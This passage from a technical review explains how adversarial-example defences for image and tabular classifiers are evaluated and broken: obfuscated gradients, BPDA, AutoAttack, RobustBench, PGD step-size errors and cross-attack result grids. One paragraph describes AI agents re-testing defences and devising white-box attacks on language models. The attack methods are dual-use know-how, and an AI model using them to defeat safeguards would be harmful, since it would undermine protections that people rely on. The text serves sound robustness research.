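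Some of the defences contain an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. This technique, which they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives a slightly wrong gradient, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 50% to 0%.

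Other defences add randomness. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons each time the network runs, so the gradient varies between runs. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is positive, and five runs give +3, −1, +2, −2 and +3. Two have the wrong sign, but the average of all five is +1, which has the correct sign. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten runs at every step and reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step.

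A long chain of computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it, and its designers considered an attack on the whole chain impractical. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the clean-up returned the picture unchanged. Accuracy under attack fell from 46% to 9%.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both use adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, which takes some of its training examples from an earlier model, kept only 15% at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training at the same ε. The accuracy originally claimed for it under a strong attack was only slightly higher than 15%.

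Adversarial training held up partly because it adds nothing to the network that blocks the gradient. The re-test also used PGD, the attack the network was trained against. PGD succeeded on many images, as expected when gradients are useful, but on no more than Mądry and colleagues had reported. Mądry's team had already run every check for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

Adding another defence to adversarial training can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The network had been trained on examples from a weaker attack designed for the encoding, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

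### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

After these results, designers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They re-attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most were left no more robust than an undefended model.

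The researchers chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, so the failure of all 13 does not show how often defences fail in general. But they fixed the list before they knew the results, and they needed no new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than those the defences' designers had used. Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without fitting it to the new defence.

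K-winners-take-all, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and its gradient at any one point is nearly useless to an attacker. The original evaluation used attacks with 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

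Another defence adds noise to the input to detect adversarial examples, assuming that the noise changes the model's scores more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image. The designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make the attacked image produce the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise in their attack, the detector caught none.

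A third defence, built on generative models, was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit an image until the model made a mistake.

Several of the 13 defences had a version that included adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these versions were less robust than adversarial training alone. Anyone who adds a component to adversarial training, including explanation-based feature selection, therefore needs to compare the combined defence with adversarial training alone under an attack designed for the combination.

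### The four parts of AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for a more modest purpose, as a minimum test for any new defence. Its four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
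- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and counts as successful if that change is within the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size by adjusting it automatically, starting at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point. On the curve d − 2d², steps of 0.1 left the attack alternating around the peak at d = 0.25. Halving the step at d = 0.2 takes the attack to that peak.

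The second loss deals with a numerical problem. A classifier first computes a score, or logit, for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the true class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4. If a designer multiplies all scores by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the probability of the true class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio for a correctly classified image is

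−(true class score − second-highest score) / (true class score − third-highest score)

This gives −3/6 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, so the attack still works. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the new loss.

### How far AutoAttack lowered published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

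These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| PGD training with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 58% | 53.4% |
| FGSM training from a random start, Wong and colleagues | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 52.4% | 18.5% |
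| New training loss in place of cross-entropy | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The established forms of adversarial training lost about 3 to 5 points. Several models with higher published scores were much less robust than the 2017 network. One fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and most of that drop came from changing the loss. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD was 69.6% with cross-entropy and 29.7% with the difference of logits ratio, so more steps or restarts with cross-entropy would probably not have exposed the problem.

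On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, against all nine networks. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network to 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.6%. That network's first layer thresholds the image, which probably hides some of the gradient. So even PGD training can produce slightly misleading gradients, although the effect here was about two percentage points.

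### RobustBench's admission rules

AutoAttack became the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard, which Bunzel still described in July 2026 as the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) required that a model generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These conditions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients in the 2018 study. Defences that break these conditions need custom attacks, so a standard test could badly overestimate their robustness.

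The designers must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, and the organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. A model can appear temporarily without its weights if its designers run the test, but the leaderboard marks the result as unverified. If another attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

The leaderboard's organisers added a warning that AutoAttack may be unreliable when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. At launch, only the k-winners-take-all model had this warning. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.4% when Square Attack was run with 30 restarts instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of another adversarially trained version to 0.16% with a custom adaptive attack. AutoAttack therefore revealed most of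 the exaggeration in the published score, but only an adaptive attack showed that almost no robustness remained.

The rule about gradients still allows MeanSparse, which makes gradients zero over only part of each feature's range. An adaptive attack on MeanSparse would show whether its small gain is real.

### Stronger attacks since AutoAttack

Newer attacks usually lower the scores of adversarially trained networks only slightly. Liu and colleagues designed sequential difference maximization (SDM) to find errors that an attack can miss when it maximises cross-entropy.

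The SDM attack first lowers the probability of the true class. In later stages it also lowers the second, third, fourth and fifth most likely classes in turn, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong class. On a PGD-trained ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 CIFAR-10 test images that the C&W attack succeeded on. SDM failed on only 20 of them.

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-34 networks at ε = 8/255. MART, one of the defences, is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on examples the model gets wrong. Subtracting their attack success rates from 100% gives these robust accuracies:

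| Attack | Standard PGD training | MART | MART's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 steps | 43.5% | 51.5% | 8.1 points |
| SDM, 500 steps | 41.2% | 45.6% | 4.4 points |
| AutoAttack | 41.3% | 44.9% | 3.6 points |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of Auto-PGD | 41.0% | 44.7% | 3.7 points |

MART loses more than half of its apparent advantage under the stronger attacks, so comparing two kinds of adversarial training can be misleading even with 500 steps of PGD.

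SDM's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. It used 15–20% of AutoAttack's computation, and its success rate, averaged over four defences and two datasets, was 0.25 points lower. For a set of large ImageNet models, Liu and colleagues report running times of about 3 hours for SDM and 112 hours for AutoAttack. They chose SDM's settings by trying combinations on some of the same networks, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

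### Can AI agents carry out re-tests?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which limits how many defences anyone can re-test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do the work. The agents had to break published defences in their original research code, and simplified versions written like homework exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but 54% of the exercises, so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

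Those results date from March 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so they probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that proposed new white-box attack algorithms against language models, tested them under a fixed computing budget and improved them over many rounds. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and *Claudini* argues that such automated search should become the minimum test for a defence. These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they concern language models. A similar search against adversarially trained image classifiers would be more direct evidence.

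### When PGD looks weaker than FGSM

Many misleading results can be corrected by running the same attack with better settings. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small neural networks to recognise phishing websites and malicious network traffic. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and attacked the networks at ten perturbation limits from 0 to 0.30. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over this range, so a higher index means a weaker attack or a more robust model.

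On the phishing data, the index was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. At the largest budget, accuracy was about 30% under FGSM and 72% under PGD. PGD is usually the stronger attack, so accuracy was expected to be lower under PGD than under FGSM.

Rajhans and Khawarey attributed the result to projection. They said that PGD takes small steps and repeatedly returns to the allowed range, which makes its total change more conservative on scaled data. But projection removes only the part of a change that exceeds the budget, so it cannot keep PGD well inside the allowed range.

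The attack settings give a simpler explanation. PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, and the published rule includes no random start, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. PGD could therefore use the full budget at the four values of ε up to 0.10, but not at the six above it. At ε = 0.30, FGSM could change a feature by 0.30, while PGD could change it by at most 0.10.

Their follow-up, Rajhans and Khawarey's *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), provides a test of this explanation. They kept 10 steps and varied the step size. The results for network traffic were as follows, with the largest possible change calculated from the settings:

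| Attack | Largest possible change at ε = 0.30 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

PGD is weaker than FGSM in the three versions that cannot reach the limit of the largest perturbation budget, and stronger in the two that can. The follow-up correctly identifies step size as the cause, but it still attributes the effect to projection. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, although the follow-up describes them as enough for a budget of 0.30. Clipping a change that is too large puts it exactly at the limit, whereas the follow-up claims that clipping keeps PGD from reaching the limit at small budgets.

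The paper also describes the problem as specific to scaled tabular data, but too small a step would cause it on images as well. The paper recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, which fixes most of the problem but leaves no margin. If a feature's gradient changes sign even once, that feature ends short of the ε limit. The original BIM settings left some margin by allowing up to 25% more movement than the budget.

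The same calculation is a useful first check when PGD appears weaker than FGSM. If the number of steps times the step size is less than the budget, the attack needs more steps or a larger step size. If the product is large enough and PGD still does worse, masked gradients become a more likely explanation.

In the first paper, the network-traffic model had 73% accuracy on clean data after adversarial training with FGSM examples, but robustness indices of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. These indices are averages, so values above the clean accuracy mean that the attacks made the model more accurate at some budgets. Label leaking is one possible cause. Whatever the cause, the reported gain from adversarial training on this dataset is not reliable evidence of robustness.

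### When a black-box attack is too weak

The follow-up study also shows that a black-box attack can fail for the same reason as a gradient attack. Rajhans and Khawarey tested XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so most tiny changes to the input have no effect. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates the gradient from such changes and therefore usually gets an estimate of zero.

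On the phishing data, XGBoost had 98.1% clean accuracy and a robustness index of 0.980 under ZOO, but 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries larger random changes. The gap averaged more than 0.5 over five repetitions on each of four datasets, so it was not due to chance.

In a smaller test on the phishing data, increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left the index at 0.920. When a result stops changing as steps increase, more steps will not make that attack stronger, but a different attack may still succeed.

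### Checks for a published result

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients, and the later re-tests suggest a few more checks. A defence can pass all of them and still be vulnerable, but if it fails any, its reported robust accuracy needs another test.

- More steps never help the defender. If the attack keeps the best point it has found, extra steps can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.
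- The number of steps times the step size is at least ε, or 2ε from a random start.
- PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM at the same budget, and random guessing does not find adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- A large enough budget drives accuracy to chance or below. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, PGD reduced a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from 43.5% accuracy at ε = 8/255 to 0.6% at 24/255. If accuracy levels off well above chance instead, the attack is failing.
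- Black-box attacks do not beat white-box ones. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. That difference was visible in their own results before anyone broke the defence.
- Accuracy under attack does not exceed clean accuracy.

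## Training on one attack and testing on another

A model that withstands the attack it was trained on may still fail under a different one. To check this, researchers train several models, each on one attack, and test every model on every attack. They arrange the results in a grid with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. A useful grid also has a row for ordinary training, as a baseline, and a column for clean data, to show how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack.

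### Reading the grid

The diagonal cells of the grid use the same attack for training and testing. They show how well a model resists the attack it was trained on, but masked gradients or label leaking can also produce a high score there. The other cells help distinguish real robustness from these effects. Single-step training on ImageNet appeared to work extremely well under one-step attacks, and only the BIM results of Kurakin and colleagues exposed its weakness.

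FGSM, BIM and PGD with the same ε all search the same box around an input. A model that makes no errors in that box withstands all three, so training on one and testing on another compares search methods rather than separate threats. Larger values of ε, other norms and random corruption produce inputs outside the box, and training inside it does not guarantee robustness to those inputs.

The results also depend on which model was used to create the altered inputs. In a white-box test, testers run each attack separately on every model they test. Some studies instead attack an undefended model once and give the same altered inputs to every model. These inputs are usually much easier for a model to withstand, as they were for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

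Even if a model scores well against each attack separately, different attacks may succeed on different inputs, so an attacker who can try several will fool it more often than any single score in the table shows.

### Larger budgets

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One version had ordinary training. The other two trained on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The test attack was PGD-20 with three restarts.

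| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD at ε = 0.1 | PGD at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Doubling the attacker's budget removed nearly all the protection of the network trained at 0.1. Durgule's conclusion that robustness does not transfer across budgets holds only for transfer to larger ones. An input that withstands every change up to 0.2 also withstands every change up to 0.1, because the larger budget includes the smaller. The network trained at 0.2 did slightly better against attacks at 0.1 than the network trained at 0.1, though it lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy. That last result comes from one small network and one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

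In the same study, the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks ended at similar values during attacks at ε = 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440). Their robust accuracies at that budget differed by only 2.3 points, so the losses were consistent with robustness there. Durgule instead compares these losses with robust accuracies at ε = 0.2, which differ by 60 points, and infers that loss is a poor guide to robustness. Mixing budgets in this way is an easy mistake to make with a grid of results.

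### Other norms

An attacker's budget can also limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of the absolute changes to all features (the ℓ1 norm). On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 features by 0.031 each, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out a change that long, but it allows a change of 0.5 to a single feature, 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other.

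For the linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the most that an attacker can shift the score is:

- 3.5ε with an ℓ∞ budget, because the absolute weights add up to 3.5.
- 2ε with an ℓ1 budget, because the attacker does best by spending it all on the feature with the largest weight.
- about 2.29ε with an ℓ2 budget, the square root of 2² + 1² + 0.5².

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours keeping the total size of the weights small, which a model can achieve by relying on a few strong features. Training against ℓ1 attacks favours keeping the largest weight small, which means spreading the decision over many features.

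Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can conflict with robustness to ℓ1 attacks. They build on a classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues that has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands a small ℓ∞ attack but fails against an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2, who can change that feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that averages the weak features withstands the ℓ1 attack, which can shift the average by at most 0.0002, but fails against the ℓ∞ attack, which can reverse the average's sign.

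In this setting, a classifier's accuracies under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks cannot add up to more than 100%. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of class +1 inputs, and an ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of class −1 inputs. In both groups, the strong feature is then usually +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The two groups have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument applies with the classes swapped, so the limit holds across both classes.

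Real images need not be as unfavourable as this problem, but Tramèr and Boneh found a similar trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks on several types of perturbation at once, using either all of them or only the one with the highest loss for each image. None of these networks was as robust to each type as a network trained on that type alone. On MNIST, training against all three norms gave only about 50% accuracy, which they attributed to gradient masking.

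*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* improved on this with a training attack that, at each step, tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had about 47% accuracy against an attacker free to choose among the three norms, compared with about 41% for earlier methods. The budgets were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. So one network can have some protection against all three norms, but the training has to include them.

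### Comparisons that include BIM

Papers rarely report BIM separately, since its results should nearly match those of PGD with the same settings. In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) tested six convolutional networks under FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W. One of their methods trains on a single attack and penalises large weights, and another adds the losses from all four attacks. On CIFAR-10, both methods reduced the drop in accuracy under PGD from 65.93% to zero.

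A drop of zero means PGD caused no net loss of accuracy, whereas even the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses about 18 points under AutoAttack. An undefended CIFAR-10 network normally loses almost all its accuracy to PGD, so even the original drop of 65.93% suggests a weak attack. The BIM formula that Pham and colleagues print clips pixels only to the valid range from 0 to 1 and not to the ε box, so an attack that follows it could exceed the budget that applies to PGD. These results are therefore weak evidence about how training on one attack carries over to another.

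A smaller comparison comes from intrusion detection, where models look for malicious network traffic. *Image-Based Dual Defense Strategy for Adversarially Robust IDS in Smart Agriculture*, by Saadouni, Gherbi and colleagues, cites a study in which Gaber and colleagues adversarially trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The forest had 93.5% accuracy under FGSM and 93% under BIM. A forest has no gradient, so the adversarial examples must have come from another model, and the similar accuracies are weak evidence of how the two attacks compare in a white-box test.

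### A full grid for credit scoring

The largest grid here comes from Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. They used about 396,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club and trained models to predict whether a borrower would repay or default. The models were a linear model (logistic regression), a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer for tabular data.

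They scaled the numerical features to a range of 0 to 1 and let the attacks change only features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income and debt. Two of the four attacks, FGSM and PGD, could change each of these features by at most ε = 0.1. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a feature from one end of its allowed range to the other.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, without a fixed budget. It treats the model as linear, moves straight towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until it has crossed. For the linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 0.3, it changes the features by about (−0.114, +0.057, −0.029), plus a little more to bring the score below zero. The first change exceeds an ε of 0.1, while the other two are well below it.

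Salt-and-pepper noise needs no gradient. It sets randomly chosen values, here 10% of them, to their minimum or maximum, and swaps some categories for others. This resembles corrupted data more than a deliberate attack on the model.

For each defence, the training data contained 80% clean and 20% attacked examples. The mixed defence used attacked examples from all four attacks. The table gives the ROC AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan as safer than a random default. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

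| Model | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| | FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| | PGD | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.855 |
| | DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| | Noise | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
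| Neural network | Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| | FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| | PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| | DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
| | Noise | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| | FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
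| | PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| | DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| | Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

FGSM and PGD training give almost the same scores under both attacks, although on image networks plain FGSM training often fails completely under PGD. Logistic regression is linear, so FGSM and PGD end at the same corner of the box of allowed perturbations and produce the same test inputs. The other two models seem to be close to linear over the few features the attacks can change, which would explain their similar scores.

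If FGSM and PGD also produce the same training examples for logistic regression, the two rows are in effect repeats of one experiment. Their AUCs differ by at most 0.001. But the model detects 71.0% of clean defaults in one and 74.5% in the other, so differences of a few points in that measure may be due to chance.

Models trained on FGSM or PGD gain no protection against noise, and score slightly lower under noise than models with ordinary training. Training on noise raises the score under noise by 0.018 for the neural network and 0.015 for the transformer, but only 0.002 for logistic regression. It gives almost no protection against FGSM or PGD.

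Niewzwaag and colleagues describe mixed training as the most balanced defence for the neural network and the transformer. Comparing the lowest score in each row supports this, but by this measure the advantage is about one point or less. For the transformer, the lowest score is 0.875 with mixed training and at most 0.864 with any other method. For the neural network, it is 0.867 with mixed training and 0.862 with the next best method. For logistic regression, mixed training has a lower minimum than ordinary training.

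No AUC in the clean column falls by more than 0.006 after adversarial training. However, the transformer trained on FGSM detects 68.4% of clean defaults, compared with 75.9% after ordinary training. It also raises fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy goes up. A lender could probably catch most of the additional defaults it misses by lowering the threshold for flagging a loan, because the ranking of the loans has hardly changed.

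### Why attacked defaults became easier to detect

Models trained on FGSM or PGD score 0.95 to 0.98 under those attacks but only about 0.90 on clean data, although a successful attack should lower a model's score. In one test fold, FGSM made defaults easier for the FGSM-trained transformer to detect. The transformer detected about 8,400 of roughly 12,300 defaults when the applications were unaltered and about 11,600 after FGSM had altered them.

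Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the features by a fixed amount, and that the trained models learn to recognise this shift in defaults. The attack settings and results support this explanation and suggest two reasons why the shift was so easy to recognise.

The attacks seem to have changed only the loans that defaulted. They aimed to make a loan look like one that the borrower would repay, and each model correctly classifies the same share of repaid loans, to three decimal places, on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests. If the attacks had changed the repaid loans too, these shares should have differed between tests. If this inference is right, every altered application was a default, so a model could recognize a default from the perturbation itself, which is a form of label leaking.

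The shifts were also large enough to notice. Annual incomes in the raw data range up to about $8.7 million, so an ε of 0.1 on the full range would equal a shift of about $870,000, or 14 standard deviations. The shift would be smaller in practice because the researchers removed implausible outliers before scaling. But even if the highest remaining income were $1 million, an ε of 0.1 would equal $100,000, which is more than three quarters of the borrowers earned in a year.

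The other reason is that the test attacks probably did not use the trained models' own gradients. For logistic regression, an FGSM step towards "repaid" on the model's own gradient can only raise the repayment score, so the share of defaults detected must fall or stay the same. After ordinary training, the attack lowers that share from 75.8% to 65.0%. After FGSM training, the share rises under attack from 71.0% to 86.8%, which a step on that model's own gradient cannot cause.

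For example, suppose an ordinary model gives a feature a weight of +2, so the attack adds 0.1 to it in every default and raises the repayment score by 0.2. In the retraining data, unusually high values of that feature occur mostly in defaults, so retraining might change the weight to −3. The stored perturbation then lowers the score by 0.3 and makes the default easier to detect. A new attack on the retrained model would subtract 0.1 and raise the score by 0.3, more than the original attack did.

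Niewzwaag and colleagues regard the smaller gains from DeepFool training as real hardening of the decision boundary, because DeepFool does not apply a fixed shift. Their results on a second dataset cast doubt on this. They repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another online lender, where the models were much less accurate. The neural network trained on DeepFool also did better under attack, scoring 0.756 under DeepFool and 0.697 on clean data. After FGSM and PGD training, the network again scored higher under those attacks (0.81 to 0.83) than on clean data (about 0.70). For logistic regression and the transformer, the increase after FGSM or PGD training was at most 0.017.

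*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a second credit study, shows a more typical pattern. During training, Baviskar generated PGD examples against the current network without aiming them at one class, using a budget of ε = 0.05 on standardised features and 10 steps of 0.01.

| Training | Clean AUC | AUC under PGD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
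| PGD | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

Here the score under attack stays below the clean score, as expected. But PGD training raised both scores by 0.008, so the attack still did as much damage as before. The trained network's predicted probabilities under attack were more accurate, with an average calibration error of about 0.03 instead of 0.08. Baviskar says the training recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, which fits the calibration result better than the AUC. The two studies use different data and budgets, so they don't measure how much of the gain in the larger grid was real, but they show how much the result can depend on how researchers generate the attacks.

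### Grids for intrusion detection

*Adversarial Robust and Explainable Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Deep Learning* (2022) reports a small grid of results for NSL-KDD, a standard dataset of network connections. The task was to classify each connection as normal traffic or one of four types of intrusion. Separate networks trained on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool examples, with ε = 0.6 on features from 0 to 1 and up to 100 iterations for PGD.

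Without adversarial training, the network's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.60 and 0.62 under the three attacks. The PGD-trained network kept its AUC of 0.87 under FGSM, but lost 9.2% of it under DeepFool and 13.65% under PGD. The study concludes that PGD training gives the most robust model. However, PGD training had no clear advantage over FGSM training against PGD, the strongest attack, where the percentages imply an AUC of about 0.75 for both networks and about 0.73 for the DeepFool-trained one.

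These were also weak tests. An ε of 0.6 is enough to make all inputs identical, so an AUC of 0.75 or 0.87 means that the attack was far from the worst case. The likely reason is that the study generated its adversarial examples on the original network and reused them to test the retrained ones.

Examples made on another model can still be a hard test. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Raj, Bastian and colleagues used FGSM examples from a convolutional network to attack an undefended random forest. At ε = 0.01 on standardised features, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%, while the convolutional network that supplied the gradients still had 95.5%. A decision tree splits data at exact thresholds, so if many records lie just beside a threshold, a tiny shift can send them all down the wrong branch.

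### Cleaning the input

A defender can try to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the model, instead of changing the model. Feature squeezing does this by rounding each feature to a limited number of values. With five bits there are 32 values, spaced about 0.032 apart on a scale of 0 to 1. A feature of 0.70 and an attacked version of 0.71 both round to 22/31, so rounding removes the perturbation. But an attacked version of 0.69 rounds to 21/31, so rounding increases the change from 0.01 to about 0.032.

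Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, used five-bit squeezing to protect a neural network:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.54% | 1.14% | 43.47% |
| Feature squeezing | 97.69% | 97.69% | 82.24% |

FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD on the undefended network, but PGD reduced it more after squeezing. An attack's strength against an undefended model therefore does not reliably predict its strength against a defended one. The identical accuracies on clean and FGSM inputs are surprising, because rounding should enlarge some changes even if it removes most of them. Readers cannot easily tell whether the attacks were strong enough to test the defence without the values of ε and the step size.

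The neural network was one of five models that voted together. The other four used decision trees, and Nguyen and colleagues added adversarial examples from two black-box attacks to the training data for these models. The full system reached 98.73% accuracy on a combined set of attacks, compared with 63.26% without the defences. The gain came from resisting the black-box attacks, since the undefended system already had 99.70% accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Those two attacks targeted only the neural network, which had a tenth of the vote. Nguyen and colleagues did not apply each defence separately to the same model, so their results cannot be used to compare adversarial training with squeezing.

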